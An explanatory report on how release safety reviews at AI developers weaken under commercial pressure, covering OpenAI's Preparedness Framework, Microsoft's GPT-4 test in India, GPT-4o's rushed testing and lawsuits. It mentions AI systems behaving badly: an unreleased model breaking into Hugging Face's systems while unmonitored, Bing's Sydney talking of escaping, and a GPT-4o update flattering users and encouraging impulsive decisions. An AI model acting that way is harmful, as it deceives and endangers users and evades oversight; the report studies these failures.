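# How safety reviews at AI developers weaken under pressure to release

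## What a release review is and how it can weaken

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and sell access to them through chatbots and coding tools. The abilities that make these models useful can also do harm. For example, a thief could use a model to find security flaws in a bank's software, and someone trying to grow a pathogen could use one to learn laboratory technique. The leading developers have therefore promised to check each new model for such dangers before releasing it, and to hold it back if the checks go badly. A release review consists of these checks and the decision whether to release the model.

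Developers write these promises down in a safety framework, a set of published rules on which dangers the company tests for and what it must do when it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company framework followed that September. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes much the same approach, in which a company names its risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each one, and is ready to pause if those safeguards are missing. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the frameworks, but not in those of Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA.

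### From training to release

The developer first trains a model to predict enormous amounts of text, then improves it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Engineers save snapshots of the model along the way, called checkpoints, and testers can start work on one of these while training continues.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's development and release into three stages: research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff and systems) and external deployment (public release). According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards. It also reports that during research OpenAI keeps the model in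 a sealed computing environment with no internet connection and monitors what it does. Safety evaluations, which test a model for capabilities and tendencies that could cause harm, typically start during research. METR found that companies schedule them during training, before deployment and again afterwards.

Staff then begin to use the model for real work. This gives it access to the internet and to OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, so the company treats this step as a large increase in risk even though no customer has used the model yet. Before staff get access, OpenAI tests the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and how easy it is to monitor. A model is easier to monitor if it writes out its intention to cheat in its reasoning. Some of the tests look for a particular failure, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay records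 of staff coding sessions to see how the new model would have behaved.

Public release involves a broader review. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI runs more safety evaluations, attacks its own safeguards with automated tools and goes back over the alerts that monitoring raised while staff used the model. For the most capable models, it also brings in outside testers. It publishes the results in a system card, a report on a model's safety tests and safeguards that some companies call a model card. OpenAI also includes summaries of some third-party assessments in its system cards, and supports assessors in publishing more after a review for confidentiality and accuracy.

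### Thresholds and gates

Capability thresholds determine what a company must do about a test result. They are the levels of dangerous ability at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 did. OpenAI may not release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At Critical, OpenAI must also have the safeguards in place during development.

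Deciding that a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement as well as scores. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a coming model named Astra. More testing followed, and by 1 September, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra*, the company believed that Astra met the threshold.

A review gate is a step that a company's own rules or the law require before the company trains a model further, lets staff use it or releases it. A gate can be blocking, meaning release cannot go ahead until the reviewer agrees, or advisory, meaning the reviewer makes a recommendation that someone else can overrule. Suppose a tester finds something odd five days before a launch and asks for two more weeks. The request would delay the launch if the gate is blocking, but at an advisory gate an executive would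 weigh the delay against the evidence the tester has so far. That evidence is incomplete, which is why the tester asked for more time.

### One procedure, step by step

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, is unusually explicit about who decides what, mostly in Appendix B. The central body is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI staff, which reviews test results and recommends whether to release. The SAG dates from the first version of the framework in December 2023. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, summarises that version in its entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

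The process starts with deciding whether a release is a covered release, meaning one to which the review rule applies. Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release to the public is covered. A significant change to an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it, is also covered if it means the earlier safety reports no longer apply. An incremental update is covered only if it brings an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. The SAG decides doubtful cases.

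Every covered model then goes through what OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, which are automated tests, each with a score set in advance to indicate that the model may have crossed a threshold. Testers use the strongest settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities. The scores go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which might mean attacks by human experts, a laboratory study or an assessment by outsiders.

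If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also reads a Safeguards Report, which describes how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each possibility, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend release, request more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones or a more limited release. OpenAI asks the group to keep such requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

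The recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision on release and may accept whatever risk remains. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's board sits above leadership and oversees safety decisions. The SSC can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision. The SSC has intervened before release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, testifying to two formal requests for delay. But Appendix B does not require leadership to wait for the board before a launch.

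This is an advisory gate, and its rules make it a fairly weak one. Leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms, which it may renew, and appoints the chair, who decides when the group needs a final decision. Leadership can also make decisions without the SAG's participation. OpenAI states explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning block a decision by refusing to let debate end. This is useful when an executive needs to withdraw a dangerous model before a committee can meet. But the wording is not limited to emergencies or to decisions that improve safety, so an executive could also use it to launch a model without waiting for the SAG.

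The framework strictly bars the release of a High model until its safeguards are good enough, but it lets the chief executive, or a delegate, judge whether they are. Record-keeping offers some protection. OpenAI commits to documenting the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. For major releases, the company also promises to publish its reasons for going ahead, but it does not promise to publish the SAG's advice.

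Later documents appear to leave this division of power in place. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, refers readers to Appendix B for how it governs deployment, and OpenAI's announcement of it on 28 May 2026 called the older framework "the foundation" of the company's approach (OpenAI, 2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release, but contained no new decision procedure. A month later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on rules that would require structured safety documentation before a frontier training run continues. The three-stage scheme of November adds reviews at earlier points. According to 日本時事新聞, however, the SAG "may" check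 the decisions at each stage while the SSC oversees them, so the SAG's role still sounds advisory.

### Seven ways a gate can weaken

A release review can fail even if no one abolishes it. The cases from 2022 to 2026 fall into seven kinds, and some belong to more than one.

1. Skipped: the company releases the model without carrying out a required step.
2. Shortened: the step takes place, but testers get too little time, or run too few tests, to find what they are looking for.
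3. Finished after release: the model goes out first, and the remaining tests or the safety report follow.
4. Run on an earlier version: testers examine one checkpoint, the company trains the model further, and customers get something that nobody tested.
5. Ruled out of scope: someone classes the release as a preview, a minor update or an internal tool, so that the review rule does not apply.
6. Overruled: the reviewer objects or asks for more time, and someone with more authority releases the model anyway.
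7. Rewritten: the company changes the rule, so that a release that would have failed the old version passes the new one.

Several of these are compatible with following the rules to the letter, so asking only whether a company broke its own rules misses a good part of the problem. Under Appendix B, an executive can release a model against the SAG's advice without breaking any rule, and so can a SAG that rules a doubtful release out of scope. The scope rule for updates is also somewhat circular, because someone has to measure an update's abilities before anyone can know that they have jumped unexpectedly. Changes to the rules are decided in the same way as releases. The SAG reviews the proposed change and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. OpenAI may also lower the required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them, provided that OpenAI has rigorously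 confirmed the rival's release, judges that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, admits the change in public and stays more protective than the rival.

The seven also differ in how easily an outsider can spot them. Anyone can compare a system card's date with the launch date, but outsiders usually learn how many days testers had, or which checkpoint they tested, only if the company or its staff disclose it. Neither fact alone shows much about whether a review was weakened. Automation can legitimately cut a week of testing to an afternoon, and OpenAI deliberately tests a version that rarely refuses, even though customers will never use it. Testing an early checkpoint becomes a problem when later training adds abilities or removes restraint.

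### Where the pressure comes from

The most obvious source of pressure is a rival's launch. In late November 2026, OpenAI argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. Companies also have a financial reason to hurry, since a finished model earns nothing while it waits for approval. Fixed dates add to the pressure, because once a company has announced an event and lined up its partners, a reviewer who wants another week is asking many people to change their plans. Releases have also become more frequent. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it could develop and deploy better models more often than ever, and gave this as a reason to rely on tests that scale. If the number of releases grows faster than the number of reviewers, each release gets less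 of their attention.

Developers have a serious counterargument, which is that use reveals dangers that tests miss. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists learning from "iterative deployment", the gradual release of successive models, as one of the company's core principles. The best evidence for this argument comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access.

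That episode shows that a longer round of the old tests would not have been enough. But a small group of users inside the company made the discovery while OpenAI could still withdraw the model, so it supports widening access slowly more than launching early. The argument also depends on monitoring being switched on. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that it was not running on the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026, because OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do. The argument is weaker still for a developer that lets anyone download its models, since it may learn of a danger from use but cannot call the copies back.

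## Reviews bypassed and overruled in 2022 and 2023: GPT-4 in India and Google's Bard

OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a joint release review in 2021, two years before the first safety frameworks appeared. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's supercomputers, and Microsoft built those models into its own products, so a dangerous model could reach the public through either company. A joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, was meant to examine the most capable models before release. Several former OpenAI insiders say that in 2022 Microsoft gave Bing users in India access to GPT-4 before the board had cleared it.

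### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft (2023) described the board to the UK government, which had asked AI companies for their safety policies ahead of its AI Safety Summit. The two companies had jointly defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment would include the model's first appearance in a product such as Bing. Each review covered the model's capabilities, and staff wrote up how they had looked for risks, how serious those risks were and what they had done about them. The file could include third-party evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

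Microsoft then ran a second safety review on its own, of the model inside the finished product. This second review makes sense because a product adds filters and standing instructions that change how the model behaves. For Bing Chat, its chatbot launched in February 2023, Microsoft listed several rounds of testing before the limited preview. It also listed new measurements of harmful and unfounded answers, and a cap on the number of exchanges in a session, since long conversations tended to drift. A Responsible AI Council, co-chaired by Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer, oversaw this work.

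It is harder to tell whether the joint board could block a release. Microsoft's description of it omits who sat on the board, how they reached a decision and whether a launch had to wait for one. Later accounts from OpenAI's side refer to things the board had or had not "approved", and The New Yorker wrote of a "required" review, which suggests that in principle a release could not go ahead without it. That would give the board more formal power than the SAG, which reviews OpenAI's releases today and whose advice the company's leadership can overrule.

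In the same document of 26 October 2023, Microsoft also told the British government that the companies had used this process for several frontier models, "including GPT-4". There is no reason to doubt this, but Microsoft did not date the review in that sentence, and it left the Indian tests out of its passage on how it launched Bing Chat. An official reading the document would have learned that the board had reviewed GPT-4, but not that people in India might have used the model before the review.

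### The test in India

The best-known account of the GPT-4 test in India is in Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which The New Yorker published in April 2026. They drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022, and users did not know which model they were talking to. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the joint board.

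OpenAI's directors, who sat on a different board that oversaw the whole company, found out by chance. According to the passage reprinted in *OpenAI #16*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, the director Tasha McCauley was leaving a meeting when an employee pulled her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that "it just was kind of completely ignored". The employee called the test a breach, so at least some staff regarded it as a violation of the rules before the directors had heard of it.

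More support came a month later in *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued in 2024, claiming that the company had abandoned its charitable purpose. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for highly capable AI and left in 2024, testified on 7 May 2026. According to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026), Campbell said that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She gave this as an example of how OpenAI had moved from research towards products.

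Lawsuits rarely produce disinterested evidence. Musk owns a competing AI company, xAI, and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,'* pointed out that he could benefit from a ruling that held OpenAI back. McCauley was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, and she has reason to defend that decision. Campbell is easier to believe because she also gave testimony that hurt Musk's case, saying that xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, according to a trial report carried by SarkariForms.

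### Dates, models and who knew

Microsoft's account of its chatbot tests in India has changed. In February 2023, after journalists found signs that people there had encountered the Bing chatbot before its launch, a spokesperson told Semafor in a statement that the company had started testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in The New York Times that some staff believed Microsoft had put a newer GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied this, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recorded at the time. Platformer was unimpressed by the charge, which was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times article. According to Madhyamam, a Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, had told the Times that GPT-4 was not involved in the Indian tests, but after The New Yorker's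 article the company confirmed that it was.

Microsoft's confirmation is the strongest piece of evidence in the case, because the company had nothing to gain from it. According to Madhyamam, though, Microsoft confirmed only which model it had tested and where. The claim that the board should have reviewed the model first, and had not, still rests on people from OpenAI and on The New Yorker's reporting.

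Most of the dates can be reconciled. According to Microsoft's 2023 statement, the chat feature started in late 2020, long before GPT-4 existed. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* dates tests in India and Indonesia to November 2022, and Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* also places the Indian test at the end of that year. The most likely explanation is that Microsoft ran one chatbot, code-named Sydney, for about two years and began running it on GPT-4 at some point in 2022. If so, the statement was accurate about how the tests began but omitted that they were using GPT-4 by the end.

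A swap of this kind is easy to overlook because a product team may see it as an upgrade to a test already under way. But the joint rule, at least as Microsoft worded it in 2023, applied to the model and would have required a review the first time anyone outside used it. This would be the most innocent explanation, but nobody has reported that Microsoft offered it, and it fits badly with the report that OpenAI had advised against the test beforehand.

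The sources also name the model differently. Campbell and Madhyamam call it GPT-4, while the New Yorker passage describes Microsoft releasing "an early version of ChatGPT", which is probably loose wording for a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. The difference matters because the need for a review depended on the model's capability. A chatbot running on an older model might have fallen below the threshold, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model and still unreleased, was what the board existed to examine.

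The accounts differ most on what Altman knew. In 2025, Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal published a detailed history of his dismissal. According to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #12*, Altman "allowed" Microsoft to run the test without the safety board's approval and then failed to tell the directors. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft went ahead against OpenAI's advice and that OpenAI's leadership was unaware at the time. These accounts cannot both be right as written, but perhaps the advice came from staff on the joint board and Altman heard about the test only once it was running. Both accounts agree that the directors did not learn of the test from him.

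Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Altman, testifying on 12 May 2026, rejected Musk's central claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had in effect tried to "steal a charity". He argued that OpenAI could not have raised the money it needed without a for-profit structure. His testimony answers a charge about money and control but does not address the missed review. OpenAI has a better defence in The New Yorker's own findings, because if the company did advise against the test, the decision to go ahead was Microsoft's.

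### What the test could have taught

In one respect, the Indian trial supports the developers' argument that use reveals dangers that tests miss. In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, published a long conversation in which the Bing chatbot called itself Sydney, talked of escaping the search engine and told him it loved him. According to Fortune (2023), users in India appear to have seen some of the same behaviour months earlier, during the limited trial that preceded the wider launch.

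Problems reported during the trial in India do not seem to have changed the launch. Microsoft told Semafor that lessons from India had helped to shape the new Bing, yet the odd behaviour appeared again within days of the preview. The Decoder concluded that Microsoft knew of the flaws and released the chatbot anyway. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because a user's complaint in November does not prove that anyone planning the February launch had read it. But a pre-release review is one of the places where somebody would have had to collect such complaints and answer for them, and without one, nobody was obliged to use the information from the trial.

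Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, also cautioned the company about putting a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 into its search engine. Microsoft treated the warning as advice. It may be the same advice that The New Yorker described or a later round of it.

thezvi thinks that the damage may be permanent. Later AI models learn from text on the internet, which now includes Sydney's conversations, and he argues that the Indian test plausibly affected every system trained since. This is speculative, and the most famous transcript came from Roose's session during the preview, not from India. The general worry is sound, however: a company can switch off a trial chatbot, but it cannot withdraw what people have already copied and posted.

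### Three features, one approval

The directors had a second reason to doubt what they heard about the safety board. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a digest of Hagey's reporting, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy, later learned that it had approved only one.

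This does not show that OpenAI released the other two without a review, and Altman might have been misinformed or have counted approvals he expected to get. Whatever the explanation, a mistaken report of approval can remove the directors' check as well as the safety review, because a director who hears that the safety board has approved a feature has no reason to ask anything further. OpenAI's directors evidently had no regular channel to the safety board. They relied on the chief executive for news of it, and he also had the most to gain from a prompt release. Toner discovered the discrepancy only because she looked into it herself.

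### Did GPT-4 Turbo need a review?

In November 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. Before the announcement, according to thezvi's summary of Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not have to go through the joint safety board. The head lawyer said he had not told Altman this.

In a video deposition shown in court in *Musk v. Altman* on 6 May 2026, Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model could skip the board's review. She said she then asked Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). According to AI Directory, she sent the model through the board anyway.

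Press reports of the deposition mention only "a new AI model", but the people and the claim match Hagey's account so closely that it is almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo. Murati is a better witness than most in this story because she spoke to both men herself, though she now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, as Futurism's *Under Oath* notes. Her quoted words establish only that two accounts of a legal opinion did not match, although several headlines had her accusing Altman of lying. He may have invented the opinion or misunderstood a looser remark. Her wider complaint, quoted by Khaleej Times, was that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

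According to the report on SarkariForms, McCauley testified that Altman wrongly cited the legal department to claim that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review "before its launch in India". No other account connects GPT-4 Turbo with India, and the Indian test took place about a year before OpenAI announced that model. Either McCauley or the reporter seems to have combined two incidents. Her testimony therefore supports the story about the lawyers but is weak evidence of when and where events happened.

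Even thezvi, who believes Altman deserved to be fired, thinks that leaving GPT-4 Turbo out of the review "was not crazy". The board had already reviewed GPT-4, and if the new version was cheaper without being more dangerous, a second full review might have found little. But nobody could know that without testing the model. OpenAI's later scope rule for updates has the same circularity. The legal department was also an odd place to look for an exemption, because lawyers can say what the agreement with Microsoft required, but whether the new model had gained abilities that mattered under that agreement is a technical question.

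If AI Directory's account is right, this safeguard worked because Murati checked. The safety board played no part, and it is hard to see how it could have, since the reviewers never see a model that an executive has declared out of scope.

### Bard and the pressure on Google

Google launched its chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, the same month OpenAI brought GPT-4 to ChatGPT. According to an article reproduced by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, ChatGPT's release had probably pushed other companies into launching. Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, called the result "a race to the bottom" and worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how they behaved. This is good evidence that Google was in a hurry, but it is not evidence that Google weakened its review of Bard, because a company can hurry and still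 listen to its reviewers.

Unlike OpenAI, Google built both the model and the chatbot, so it had no partner that could launch before the reviewers knew. When one company controls both, a review is more likely to fail between the reviewers and the executive who decides. Suppose a reviewer writes that a chatbot is not ready, and a manager changes this to say that some risks remain. The manager may have good reasons for editing the review, such as correcting a factual error or adding a risk that the reviewer missed. But the executive sees only the edited version and can approve the launch in good faith.

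An outsider would need different records to detect each problem. For a launch like the one in India, it would be enough to know when the safety board gave its approval and when the first user got access. If an assessment had been edited, the records would still show a completed review and an approval that came before access, so an investigator would need the reviewer's original draft and would have to ask the reviewer whether the changes were fair.

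## GPT-4o: a week of testing in 2024 and an update released despite testers' doubts in 2025

OpenAI says its staff completed GPT-4o's safety tests before the model launched on 13 May 2024, so a record of approval dates would show nothing wrong. But people close to the work complained that testers had only a week, because the company's leaders had already chosen the launch date. A year later, before OpenAI launched an update to the same model, some of its expert testers sensed that something was off. The company released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

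### The launch date and the week of tests

GPT-4o, which handles text, images and sound, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, then five months old. The Washington Post described how this went in a July 2024 article, which the Sun Journal reprinted. The article relied on three people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

The three people said OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date, and some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet it. Before testing began, the company invited employees to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

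The party proves little, although it is the most quoted detail. A company can cancel a party, and the employees who complained also expected GPT-4o to pass. They were dismayed that OpenAI was treating its new safety procedure as an afterthought, rather than worried that this model was dangerous.

A member of the preparedness team, which runs the catastrophic-risk tests, also spoke to the Post anonymously and gave the fullest account of the schedule. In April he saw that time would be tight and spoke to company leaders, including Mira Murati. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so that it could start as soon as it had the final model. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also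 warned the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that there would be little time to study the results.

The fallback plan is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, because it meant that an alarming test result would have changed which model the company launched in May. It also suggests that the date was firm, since nobody has described a plan for launching later. The plan covered only alarming results, but a hurried week of testing is more likely to produce an ambiguous one, such as a score close to a threshold, which testers would need time to investigate and the SAG would need time to discuss.

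### What OpenAI conceded and what it denied

The two sides partly agree. The preparedness team member acknowledged that the tests took a single week and that the timing had been "squeezed". He called it "just not the best way to do it" and said the team had resolved not to do it again. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson for OpenAI, acknowledged that the launch had been "stressful for our teams" and said the company would allow more time in future. However, the testing of its o3 model in 2025 drew the same complaint.

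They disagree about whether a week was enough. The team member said it was enough time to complete the tests. Held said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", had carried out extensive internal and external testing, and had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. One anonymous source said the process had failed, but none of the critics in the Post's report named a required test that OpenAI left out. The framework called for outside auditors and specialists with doctorates only if the risks were high enough, so doing without them would not necessarily have broken the rules. The evidence shows only that OpenAI shortened the review.

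Both accounts could be accurate. Testers who have rehearsed can get through a fixed list of tests in a week. Following up a strange result in that time is much harder, since it might mean rewriting the questions, finding a biologist to look at the answers and giving the SAG a chance to disagree. People outside OpenAI don't know whether any such result appeared. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the Post that outsiders had "no meaningful assurances" that companies follow their own policies.

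Two former employees' statements, often cited in accounts of the GPT-4o tests, support the view that OpenAI habitually hurried, but they are not evidence of what happened during the week of testing. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The fuller quotation in the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) begins "over the past years", so he was describing a long trend. William Saunders, a research engineer, complained of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates, but he had left in February, three months before GPT-4o came out.

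### The testing week in court

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would put on trial whether the company had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". OpenAI offered the family its sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing.

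The family's lawyers set out the argument in detail in their revised lawsuit, the *First Amended Complaint* (Edelson, Wade-Scott, Scharg and colleagues, 2025). They use the Post's reporting but go beyond it in several places.

| | The Post | *First Amended Complaint* |
|---|---|---|
| Launch date | OpenAI's leaders set it | Altman moved it forward, to the day before a Google event |
| Time for testing | One week | One week instead of the planned months |
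| Objections | Employees complained | Safety staff demanded more time to attack the model, and Altman personally overruled them |
| Source of "We basically failed at the process" | An anonymous person familiar with the matter | An OpenAI employee |

The claim about Altman is the most serious of these because it would mean the review was overruled as well as shortened. The lawyers name no source for it. They make most of their allegations "upon information and belief", a phrase that lets plaintiffs allege what they expect to prove later. Two Tech Justice Law complaints from June 2026, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), repeat both the overruling and the one-week claim and quote the same anonymous source, but this repetition should not count as corroboration.

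Even if the lawyers can prove all of it, they still have to link the rushed testing to the harm. The tests that OpenAI compressed into a week covered catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Another month of those tests would not have shown how GPT-4o talks to a despairing teenager over hundreds of messages. OpenAI also released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so the version Adam was using by the spring of 2025 had probably changed since the launch tests.

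The lawyers have a better argument about the kind of test OpenAI used. According to Edelson and colleagues, the GPT-5 system card from August 2025 gave GPT-4o a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-question tests, but only 73.5% in conversations of several turns. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. OpenAI reported the lower score more than a year after GPT-4o's launch, so it does not show what anyone knew in May 2024. But it does suggest that the first tests missed a serious weakness, and more time would have helped only if someone had used it to build longer test conversations.

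The lawyers also blame the deadline for contradictions in the rules that GPT-4o followed. On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced its old guidelines with the Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. The old guidelines called for a refusal when a user asked for self-harm content, but the new ones told the model to let distressed users feel heard, point them to help and stay in the conversation. Elsewhere in the complaint, the lawyers call this change intentional, and the timing alone cannot show that OpenAI wrote the rules in a hurry. Some clinicians might defend the new approach, since a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to.

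### Where the cases stand

California has gathered the state lawsuits over GPT-4o into one proceeding in San Francisco (Tech Justice Law, *Case Update*). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) covered the first dozen. By 1 December 2026 there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The cases are still at an early stage. In August, Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Press coverage up to the start of December mentions neither a trial date nor a ruling on OpenAI's liability.

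In a related federal case, Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate is suing OpenAI. Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after hundreds of hours with GPT-4o, which had allegedly encouraged his delusions, according to the Daily Journal. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the lawsuit because of a parallel case in the state courts. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 and accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law, Courthouse News reported. His ruling settled only whether the case could continue. Eight state attorneys general filed lawsuits in October, which Bernard and Hendrix (2026) compare to the states' earlier claims against Meta in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

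OpenAI's known defences do not depend on how well it tested the model. According to Focal News, OpenAI argues in San Francisco that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside the strict rules on defective products. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a Florida case over a 2025 mass shooting, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

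If the first defence succeeds, the week of testing may become more important. Under strict product liability, the families have to show that the design was defective, however careful the company was. Without that claim, they would have to rely mainly on negligence, which depends on whether OpenAI took reasonable care, and a hurried review would be some of their best evidence. They could also demand the company's internal records, which might finally show what the SAG received and when.

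### An update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that it considered minor, and it finished the next day. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is an unusually frank account of how the update passed the company's review.

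OpenAI trains its updates with reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each answer, for instance on whether it is correct, helpful and safe. The weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which people tend to use to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked good separately but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

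The company had four kinds of check before an update reached everyone:

- **Offline evaluations** are fixed sets of questions that staff run without involving users, covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results for this update generally looked good.
- **Safety evaluations** were the only check that OpenAI described as blocking. They dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might cause, although they also covered answers about suicide and health. OpenAI had tests for deception and hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods), but mostly used them to track progress. Models that might be at the frontier faced further tests for catastrophic risks.
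- **Spot checks**, which staff called "vibe checks", meant that experienced model designers spent time talking to the model and judged whether its behaviour seemed right. Some of them said that this one felt slightly off.
- **A/B tests** gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like it.

None of these checks measured sycophancy directly, even though the Model Spec discouraged it. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on its models, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the expert testers did not name it and were mainly concerned about a change in tone and style.

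The update had good scores, but a few experts had raised what OpenAI called "subjective flags". OpenAI released it anyway, mainly because the trial users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

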